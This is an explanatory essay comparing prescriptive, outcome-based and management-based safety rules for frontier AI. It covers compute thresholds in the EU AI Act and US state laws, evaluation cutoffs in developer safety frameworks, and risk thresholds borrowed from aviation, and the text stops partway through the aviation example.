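# Prescriptive thresholds and performance-based requirements in frontier AI safety rules

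## Three ways to write a safety rule

Governments and AI companies have begun to write safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some of these rules depend on a number fixed in advance. For instance, a developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model has duties that developers below that threshold don't. Other rules would require a result, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below a stated level, and leave the developer to work out how. Others require the developer to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. Regulators of buildings, cars, food and chemicals used all three approaches long before anyone applied them to AI, and much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from that work.

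The AI rules respond to concerns that models could help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or could copy themselves and cause harm without human direction. Developers and outside testers check for these abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, in which they give a model tasks that would be useful to an attacker, such as finding a software flaw, and record how well it does.

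### One stair, three rules

A stair is a simpler hazard than an AI model, and legislators have regulated it in all three ways.

A prescriptive rule fixes in advance the number, design or action that counts as compliance. For example, *§ 1910.25 Stairways*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to keep workplace stairs at an angle of 30 to 50 degrees from the horizontal, with risers (the height of each step) of at most 9.5 inches and treads (the depth) of at least 9.5 inches, all of which an inspector can check with little more than a tape measure.

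A performance-based requirement, also called an outcome-based one, states the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated party. England's building regulations take this form. Requirement K1, which the UK government's *Approved Document K* (2013) reproduces, is that builders make stairs in such a way "as to be safe for people moving between different levels". The requirement contains no dimensions, but under the accompanying guidance a private stair may have steps 150 to 220 mm high and 220 to 300 mm deep, at a pitch of no more than 42 degrees. A builder who follows the guidance is presumed to comply, and one who prefers another design can discuss it with the local building inspectors. For stairs in general use, the guidance sets a maximum rise of 170 mm, about 7 cm lower than the American workplace maximum for much the same hazard.

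A management-based rule requires the regulated party to plan for, document and manage its own risks. As first made, the UK government's *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks to staff and to others whom the business affects, to arrange for those risks to be controlled and monitored, and to review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid. Employers with five or more staff must write down the main findings, and the inspector reads this record. The regulations set no riser height for stairs, so the employer chooses how to make a steep stair to a stockroom safer, and might fit a handrail, install a brighter lamp, or keep the heavy boxes on the ground floor.

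Each of these can fail. A stair can meet every required dimension and still be hard to use safely while carrying a tray. A builder told only to make a stair safe may learn after an accident that a court considers it unsafe. A builder required to assess the risks can write an excellent assessment and never fit the handrail.

Regulations often mix these kinds of rule. The US standard for car brakes, *§ 571.135 Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes one feature directly: the driver must work the main brakes with a foot control. Much of the rest concerns results. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes a series of tests in which the brakes must stop the car within specific distances. To make the results comparable, the standard also fixes the test conditions, including the air temperature (0 to 40 °C), the wind speed (at most 5 metres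 per second) and the grip of the road surface. An outcome rule can therefore contain many numbers. A stopping distance is still an outcome because it measures what people want brakes to do, while a foot control is only a means to that end.

According to the trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International, the brake pedal now fits badly with driverless cars, which send braking commands electronically, while the physical targets have not changed. Even the outcome half of the standard depends slightly on the old design, because it measures stopping distance from the moment somebody applies force to the brake control.

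Writers on regulation do not use these labels consistently. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter of a report on high-hazard industries, replaces them with a grid. A command can concern means or ends, and it can target one link in the causal chain (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro). Requiring a particular valve is micro-means, capping sulphur dioxide emissions is micro-ends, requiring a safety-management programme is macro-means, and requiring a workplace free of recognised hazards is macro-ends. According to the chapter, people have called both the emissions cap and the management programme "performance-based", although a management rule prescribes actions and allows no substitute for them.

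The micro and macro distinction matters for AI because "require an outcome" could mean two very different things. A micro-ends rule might cap how often a model gives testers usable help with a weapon, and a laboratory could check that in a week. If the rule instead capped the yearly probability of catastrophe, it would be a macro-ends rule, and no laboratory can measure that probability. Test scores are harder to classify. A score measures something the model does, which makes it look like a stopping distance. But nobody wants a low score for its own sake, and if the score alone determines whether the developer has complied, the rule works much like the 9.5-inch riser rule.

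### When each kind suits

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of how to choose among the three. It sorts rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. Management-based rules apply when a firm plans, prescriptive rules (which the paper calls "technology-based") when it acts, and performance-based rules when its actions produce results. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any of the three would work. A regulator could even write an infinitely detailed design code and amend it whenever the technology changed. In practice, the firm usually knows more than the regulator about how to reduce the harm it causes, and it has little reason to spend money on learning more or to share what it knows.

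The choice then depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the outcome. Firms are alike in this sense if most of them run similar operations at a given time and their technology stays fairly stable.

| | Regulator can measure the outcome cheaply | Regulator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Firms alike, technology stable | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
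| Firms differ, or technology changes fast | Performance-based | Management-based |

A regulator can look for one good method and require all firms to use it if they are alike, but if they differ, that method will be wasteful at some plants and useless at others. When the regulator can measure the outcome, a performance-based rule will generally cost less than a prescriptive one because each firm can choose its cheapest way to comply or invent a cheaper one, though this advantage shrinks as the outcome gets harder to measure.

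Management-based rules are for the remaining situation, where the regulator can neither name the right method nor measure the result. Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes, and processing methods kept changing. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to analyse its own hazards and control them. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of this approach as only potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can get firms to take the public's goals seriously when they plan and then to carry out the plan.

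Frontier AI seems to belong in the same corner, though its placement is not secure. The few developers resemble one another at any given moment, but their methods change from year to year, so the stability half of the condition fails. Regulators also have no accident rate to measure, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened. However, Coglianese and Lazer count a well-correlated proxy for the outcome as good enough, and a regulator who found one for AI risk could move the whole problem into the left-hand column.

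### Rules and standards

Lawyers have an older dispute that sounds like this one. They call a speed limit of 60 a "rule" and a duty to drive with reasonable care a "standard". The legislator decides beforehand what a rule requires, while a judge or official decides afterwards what a standard required.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this dispute to frontier AI and treat specificity as a matter of degree. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is near one end, and a duty to evaluate every model by a named protocol is near the other. Compared with general wording, specific wording gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, but it adapts less well, goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking.

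A rule's specificity does not determine which of the three kinds it is. A required stopping distance and "stairs shall be safe" are both performance-based, though only the first is exact. Management-based rules vary just as much. "Suitable and sufficient" leaves nearly everything open, while the US rules for chemical plants that Coglianese and Lazer describe require firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. More precise wording might answer the complaint that an outcome requirement is vague, but not the separate complaint that nobody can verify the outcome.

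### Three jobs for a number

Numbers turn up in all three kinds of rule, and they do different work there.

A scope trigger determines who must follow the rule. In US chemical-safety law, a firm that uses more than a specified quantity of a listed substance must run a safety programme. The quantity does not limit how much the firm may use, so it may use ten times as much if it runs the programme.

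An action trigger decides when a duty starts. The food-safety system that American meat plants follow, known as HACCP, has each plant identify the points on its line where it can control a hazard and set a value for each. If a reading passes that value, the plant must correct the process, find the cause and keep the affected food off the market. (The trade calls this value a "critical limit", which does not help.)

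A limit sets a level that nobody may exceed. For example, a rule may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, and the employer may meet the cap by ventilating the workplace, providing masks or no longer using the chemical.

In AI, a compute threshold is an amount of training computation, usually used as a scope trigger. An evaluation cutoff is an action trigger, a test result that requires a safeguard, a report or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit, a stated probability and severity of harm that the developer may not exceed.

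Many disputes about thresholds come from confusing these jobs. The fact that a model above some compute line may be harmless is a serious objection to a ban on training such models. It is a weak objection to a scope trigger, because crossing the line may only require the developer to assess the model. Schuett and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an initial filter. The developer of a model above the line must assess its risks, and the assessment determines whether further duties apply. The confusion also makes some arguments for compute thresholds look stronger than they are. Officials can easily count compute, which is a good reason to use it for deciding who must file a report, but a poor reason to use it for deciding what nobody may build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and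 advises legislators to work out what a policy is for before choosing its threshold.

A scope trigger for "frontier" models raises a further difficulty because the word has two meanings. In *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), a summary of a series of expert workshops, Toner and Fist distinguish models at or near the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of riskiness. A threshold meant to track the cutting edge has to rise as the field advances, whereas one that marks a level of danger should stay the same even as more models pass it, eventually including ordinary ones. People who agree on today's threshold may therefore disagree about next year's. Toner and Fist thought the moving definition was the more feasible basis for regulation, with the aim of letting governments see what is coming.

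### Proxies and their two errors

A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what regulators care about. Some proxies are nearly perfect. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator doesn't need a detector to know how much carbon dioxide a plant emits, because it can estimate emissions well from the plant's inputs.

Training compute is a much looser proxy for danger. Schuett and colleagues point out that it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Each step weakens the correlation. If, for illustration, compute correlated with capability at 0.8 and capability with risk at 0.8, and compute affected risk only through capability, then the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

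A loose proxy makes a rule both over-inclusive, because it covers harmless cases, and under-inclusive, because it misses dangerous ones. The developer of a very large model with no dangerous skills has to carry out an assessment that finds nothing. As an example of under-inclusion, Toner and Fist mention narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Advanced versions could pose serious risks while looking nothing like the big general-purpose models that people mean by "the frontier."

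A lower compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones. Schuett and colleagues expect cautious regulators to accept that trade and permissive ones to refuse it. Only a better proxy for danger reduces both errors. How serious each error is also depends on how the threshold is used. Catching a harmless model wastes some staff time if the threshold only determines which models the rule covers, but it may keep a useful product from existing if the threshold is a limit.

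People also adapt to proxies. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many individuals and businesses have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect that if heavy duties begin at a compute threshold, AI developers will similarly find creative ways to account for how much compute a system used.

### Counting training compute

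The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A standard estimate of the number needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that it processes in training.

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model first multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

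Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That puts it between two regulatory thresholds, 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US executive order that has since been rescinded. With the same training data, a model with about 107 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold, and one with about 1.07 trillion would reach the upper.

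A developer normally plans N and D before training starts, so it can work out in advance whether it will cross a threshold. Schuett and colleagues treat this predictability as a basic requirement for any definition of scope. Capability cannot meet that requirement, because abilities can appear unpredictably during training and a duty that applies before training cannot depend on them. The estimate ignores some smaller calculations, and it does not settle whether to count abandoned runs or the computation used to generate training data with another model. The smaller calculations make no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly four times one threshold and well below the other. But the regulator's counting method could decide whether a developer with an estimate of 0.98 × 10²⁵ crosses the lower threshold.

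## The case for fixed numbers

People who defend compute thresholds usually concede that compute is a crude measure of danger. They argue that a government must decide which few models deserve a closer look before anyone knows what those models can do, and that no better number is available at that point. Evaluation cutoffs apply later, once there is a model to test. A developer that has said in advance which result will make it act has less room to talk itself out of acting.

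### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They add a step, the model's loss, to the argument that more compute leads to more capability and so to more risk. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, as a developer uses more compute, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability then raises risk, partly because more people come to depend on a capable model. Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler accept that these relationships are approximate, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

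Much of the case for fixed numbers is about timing, since a developer can estimate compute before training starts and some precautions cannot wait for test results. If thieves copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) during training, a worrying test result a month later comes too late to stop them. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

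Compute is also easy to count and hard to hide. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would take rather more, because chips in a large cluster do not run at full speed. Often a cloud company owns the chips and rents them out, and it can confirm how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design.

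Bommasani and colleagues are less sure of this advantage. They note that outsiders can rerun a safety test to confirm its result, whereas checking a compute figure may require a way to monitor the developer's machines. They also suggest that some kind of outside check is desirable, because an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and this led to widespread "null compliance".

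Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might arrange a low score on a particular benchmark without its customers noticing any difference, but if it trains with less compute and the same methods, it gets a weaker model. This argument holds for a developer that actually trains with less compute. It doesn't address the creative accounting that Toner and Fist expected, where a developer uses just as much compute but counts it differently. Only detailed counting rules can deal with that kind of accounting.

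Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. At the chip-rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they call optimistic, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. A compute threshold is therefore a rough test of a developer's financial resources. Employee count would work worse, according to Bommasani and colleagues, because leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can have relatively few employees, while the rule would cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

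A fixed threshold protects small developers less as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $3.6 million after two years and $1.9 million after four.

### The price of testing everything

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Newsom asked whether the law should consider cost and computation at all, or should evaluate a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 essay in Transformer, replies that evaluating risks would mean running expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford.

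Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full set of dangerous-capability tests costs $200,000 per model. Testing every model would cost $200 million. If a compute threshold selected 20 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing would cost $4 million and miss one dangerous model. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the missed model would cause modest harm or a catastrophe. So the dispute depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is an empirical question.

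According to the essay, few dangerous models are likely to fall below a compute threshold, at least at first. The essay focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but some model may soon have, and argues that these abilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. Leading developers had released their models in waves, and the models within each wave were roughly equal in size and ability. A regulator could therefore set the threshold between one wave and the next, have the new models tested, and raise the threshold if the tests found no dangerous abilities. This method can catch the first dangerous model but not the smaller models that reach the same ability a few years later, a problem the essay sets aside.

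The essay addresses the objection that newer models gain much of their ability from other kinds of computation, such as reasoning at length before they answer. It replies that regulators could count that computation too, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The essay admits that the second option is "a bit of a fudge". That option also loses much of the appeal of a compute threshold, because nobody can apply it before testing the model.

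Heim and Koessler argue that the looser the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the duty should be. Like Schuett and colleagues, they would use the threshold to trigger notification and an assessment, and base any further requirements on the results. They would also have it trigger a few precautions, such as tight security, that the developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

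Bommasani and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, with less enthusiasm. They advise against using compute thresholds alone and say that, if legislators use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an initial filter. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) questioned 166 experts in late 2024. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role compute should play.

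*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes an even more modest use for the number, which is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time rather than to mark a fixed level of ability. This use is easier to defend against the objection that better methods keep making each operation more productive. If every developer's methods improve by the same factor, ranking models by compute gives the same order as before. But a threshold that tracks the most advanced models has to keep rising.

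Some people want to use compute thresholds as limits on training. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, explains a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any later round of training above 10²³. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the first limit. The defence of thresholds as a first filter doesn't support such limits, which would need a different argument, for instance that governments which distrust one another can count chips more easily than they can agree on what a test result means.

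### The numbers in law

The United States set the first government threshold of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts. The same number has since appeared in state law and abroad.

| Law | Number | What the number decides | In effect |
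|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Whether a model counts as general-purpose | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Whether the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Which developers have duties, and how many | January 2026 |
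| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Which developers have duties | January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Which systems carry extra safety duties | January 2026 |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

All of these are scope triggers. The American laws add a revenue test, even though Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California's governor at his request, cautioned against generic measures of company size. A revenue test protects start-ups more reliably than a compute threshold, because the protection doesn't weaken as chips get cheaper. But it also lets a well-funded laboratory with a very large model and few customers escape the heavier duties.

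The European threshold is ten times lower than the others, and the procedure around it is the most elaborate.

### How the European presumption works

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to make this estimate before the main training run begins.

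The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. This period starts when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before training begins. The developer must give its compute figure to two significant digits and explain how it reached that figure. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission but should keep monitoring its compute use, since later training could push the model over the threshold.

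European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classifies any such model as posing systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof, because without it a regulator would have to show that a model was among the most capable in the world before applying these duties.

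When it sends its notice, the developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The developer cannot rely on safeguards, such as a promise to make the model refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission regards them as part of managing a risk that still exists. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so a developer cannot delay them by submitting a hopeless rebuttal.

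The comparison with "the most advanced models" changes as the field advances, and the European Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer at 1.2 × 10²⁵ should therefore find rebuttal easier than one at 2.4 × 10²⁵, and both should find it easier in a year when rivals are training much larger models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, though the developer must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the developer respond.

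The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

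Rebuttal and designation address the two errors a proxy can make. Rebuttal is meant to exempt harmless models that the threshold caught, and designation to catch dangerous ones that it missed. Designation is the weaker remedy because someone has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold, and nobody is obliged to tell the Commission about it, whereas a developer with a harmless model has every reason to ask for an exemption.

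The procedure has been backed by penalties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What goes into the count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission interprets this to mean that developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. If a developer uses another model to generate 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible.

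The exclusions from the compute count matter as much as the inclusions. Developers need not count compute used for safety tests, or for failed experiments that only taught their staff something. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one, they need not count the compute that trained the larger model. If a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a student uses 5 × 10²⁴ for its own training plus 10²⁴ for private examples that the teacher generates, the student's total is 6 × 10²⁴. That is under the threshold, even though the student gains some of the capability produced by the teacher's larger training run.

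Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run. They argued that the scaling laws describe that run alone, that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune too often to keep recounting. The argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Erben and colleagues point to abilities that come from long reasoning, machine-written data and training by self-play, and conclude that the link between the main run and ability has weakened. A broader count captures those changes better but loses some of the simplicity that made compute appealing as a measure.

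Whatever the method, an estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 0.98 × 10²⁵ might therefore have used anything from about 0.69 to 1.27 × 10²⁵ and still have met this standard. In practice, the statute's exact threshold is a band. This imprecision does little harm when the largest models exceed the threshold many times over, but it would do more if crossing the threshold led to a ban.

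The 10²³ figure for general-purpose models shows how officials can arrive at such a number. The Act mentions models with a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Commission chose a round number near the lower end. It had dropped several smaller academic models from an earlier list because it thought they did not represent the models the law should cover. The number is only an indication, so a system that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

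The threshold is relative for companies that modify someone else's model. Roughly speaking, a company becomes responsible for the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the modification crosses the relevant threshold, the law presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too.

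The Commission chose a fraction to ensure equal treatment. Training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a single fixed amount would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present, which is consistent with Heim and Koessler's figures, where the largest typical case of fine-tuning used about 14% of the compute of the main run. But a modification can remove a model's safeguards while using too little compute to reach the threshold.

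### From a threat to a pass mark

Once a compute threshold has picked out a model, Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds based on tests of what the model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. Consumer safety law also uses thresholds that can be tested. Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit of 100 parts per million for lead in the accessible parts of children's products. A laboratory can measure lead directly, but no instrument measures danger in a language model, so an AI developer has to build its cutoff in stages.

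The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. A person with some training in biology, for example, might want to grow a known pathogen but fail because laboratory procedures keep going wrong. The developer then derives a capability threshold from this, such as the ability to give that person enough help to succeed. Next it needs a test, perhaps a set of faulty procedures for the model to correct. Lastly, it chooses the score at which the model counts as having reached the threshold, such as the score that experienced virologists get.

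Each stage narrows the question. Critics can dispute any stage, but they can point to the one they think is wrong. That is harder when a company says only that it considered the matter carefully and found its model safe.

The leading developers build such cutoffs into their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that match capabilities to safeguards. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, covers the threat that AI could speed up AI research faster than safety work can keep up. It sets the capability threshold at a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. One of the early-warning tests that Anthropic used in 2025 drew on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and included only the hardest problems, those that would take a human engineer more than an hour. The pass mark was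 an average success rate above 50%.

A model that scores 51% has plainly not replaced a junior researcher. The threshold was meant to be cautious, so that a score below it would give some assurance and anything higher would prompt a closer look. As models improved, they approached or exceeded many such thresholds, and the tests stopped giving assurance. Anthropic came to rely more on judgement, including surveys asking its staff whether a new model could do a junior colleague's job. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on periodic risk reports, in which the company argues its overall case.

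Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's tests include questions about laboratory work, on which a model's scores can be compared with those of human experts. An internal group of safety staff treats the scores as indications, weighs them with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. A strict pass mark might have let that model through without the extra safeguards, so relying on judgement does not always lead to a quicker release.

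Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an early warning. In the February 2025 version, one of its cyberattack thresholds was the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The company tests models on hacking challenges and sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it becomes that dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, but it did not conclude that the model had the dangerous capability.

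These companies also used to schedule tests by fixed numbers. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) doubled. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Both companies later replaced these intervals with more general commitments. Across all three frameworks, the numbers that trigger an inquiry have lasted best. The companies now mostly settle inquiries by argument rather than by a number, largely because of weaknesses in the tests.

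### Deciding in advance

Fixed numbers help developers plan, whether they measure compute or evaluation results. A compute threshold is predictable, so a developer can hire evaluators and budget for security before it rents any chips. An evaluation cutoff helps less, because the developer gets the score only after it has spent much of the money. But if the cutoff is published, its engineers can at least see which safeguards they may need to have ready.

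Fixed numbers are also easier to enforce. An official needs little expertise to compare a reported figure with a threshold, and the developer cannot reply with a long argument about what the threshold means. The European Commission uses compute to define general-purpose models partly because many companies have to work out whether the law covers them and need conditions that are "simple to check". Only the comparison is easier, however. Officials still have to find out whether the reported figure is true, which may take real work given the 30% leeway and the list of exclusions.

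Under a fixed threshold, developers that report the same figure also face the same rules, whatever their nationality, reputation or political connections. This matters in an industry with so few firms that officials and executives know one another. However, the treatment is fair only to the extent that the figure tracks danger. If two developers build equally dangerous models, one efficiently with 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other wastefully with 1.2 × 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁵ burdens only the second.

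The argument about pressure applies most strongly to evaluation cutoffs. A company might have spent several hundred million dollars on a model and expect a rival to launch within the week. If its policy is to hold back any model that gives "meaningful" help to an attacker, the people who want to launch can conclude in good faith that the help is not quite meaningful. If the cutoff is 50% and the model scores 53%, they can still blame the test or the margin of error, but they must explain why a number they chose in calmer conditions no longer applies. Employees and outside evaluators can see the exception and object to it.

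That protection depends on how hard the number is to change. A company that wrote its own cutoff can rewrite it, and all three companies have revised their frameworks as their models improved. They had good reasons, since many of the old tests had stopped being informative, but an outsider would struggle to tell a justified revision from one that merely suited the company. A developer in Europe cannot change the 10²⁵ threshold, though it can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides.

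## The case for requiring outcomes

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can ask the European Commission for an exemption, but it then has to argue about how dangerous the model is. Supporters of outcome requirements think every developer of a powerful model should have to make that argument. They would also let the developer count its safeguards, which the Commission ignores when it considers an exemption. The law would set a maximum level of risk, and the developer would have to show that its model stays below it, using whatever methods it likes.

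### Why regulate the result

Suppose two companies have each built a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. One company runs the model on its own computers, blocks dangerous requests and bans users who keep making them. The other publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and train the safeguards away. The models may have used the same compute and score the same on a capability test, but the second puts the public in more danger. A rule based on compute or test scores would treat the companies alike, while an outcome requirement would be stricter with the second.

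Outcome requirements also tend to last longer. The stopping distances in the American brake standard still make sense for a car with no brake pedal. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that rules naming particular tests or training techniques could go out of date and lock in poor practices, and that developers would have little reason to invent anything better than the rules required. A limit on the chance of mass deaths would not need rewriting when developers found a new way to train models, although the method of estimating that chance might need to change.

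Requiring outcomes also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If a rule prescribes safeguards, officials have to work out which ones are good enough, though they know less about the models than the developers do. Under an outcome requirement, the developer has to work this out and convince the officials. This matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a developer facing an evaluation cutoff can release it because no test result forbids that, while a developer that must demonstrate safety can't. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for US legislation that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, applies the same principle to disputed safeguards, proposing that development or deployment halt until the dispute is resolved.

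Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits industries where experts are unsure which precautions work, rules are slow to change, firms know much more than regulators, the stakes are high, and the few firms involved can afford the work. In their view, frontier AI meets most of these conditions, though experts disagree about how high the stakes are. The approach usually costs developers more and depends heavily on officials' judgement, so they do not think it is always better.

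### A tolerable level of risk

The most exact kind of outcome requirement is a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The threshold does not specify how many flight computers or hydraulic lines a manufacturer must install.

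Guidance from Europe's aviation regulator explains where the number came from. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all such failures together could have a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance then assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divides the allowance among them:

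10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each kind of failure

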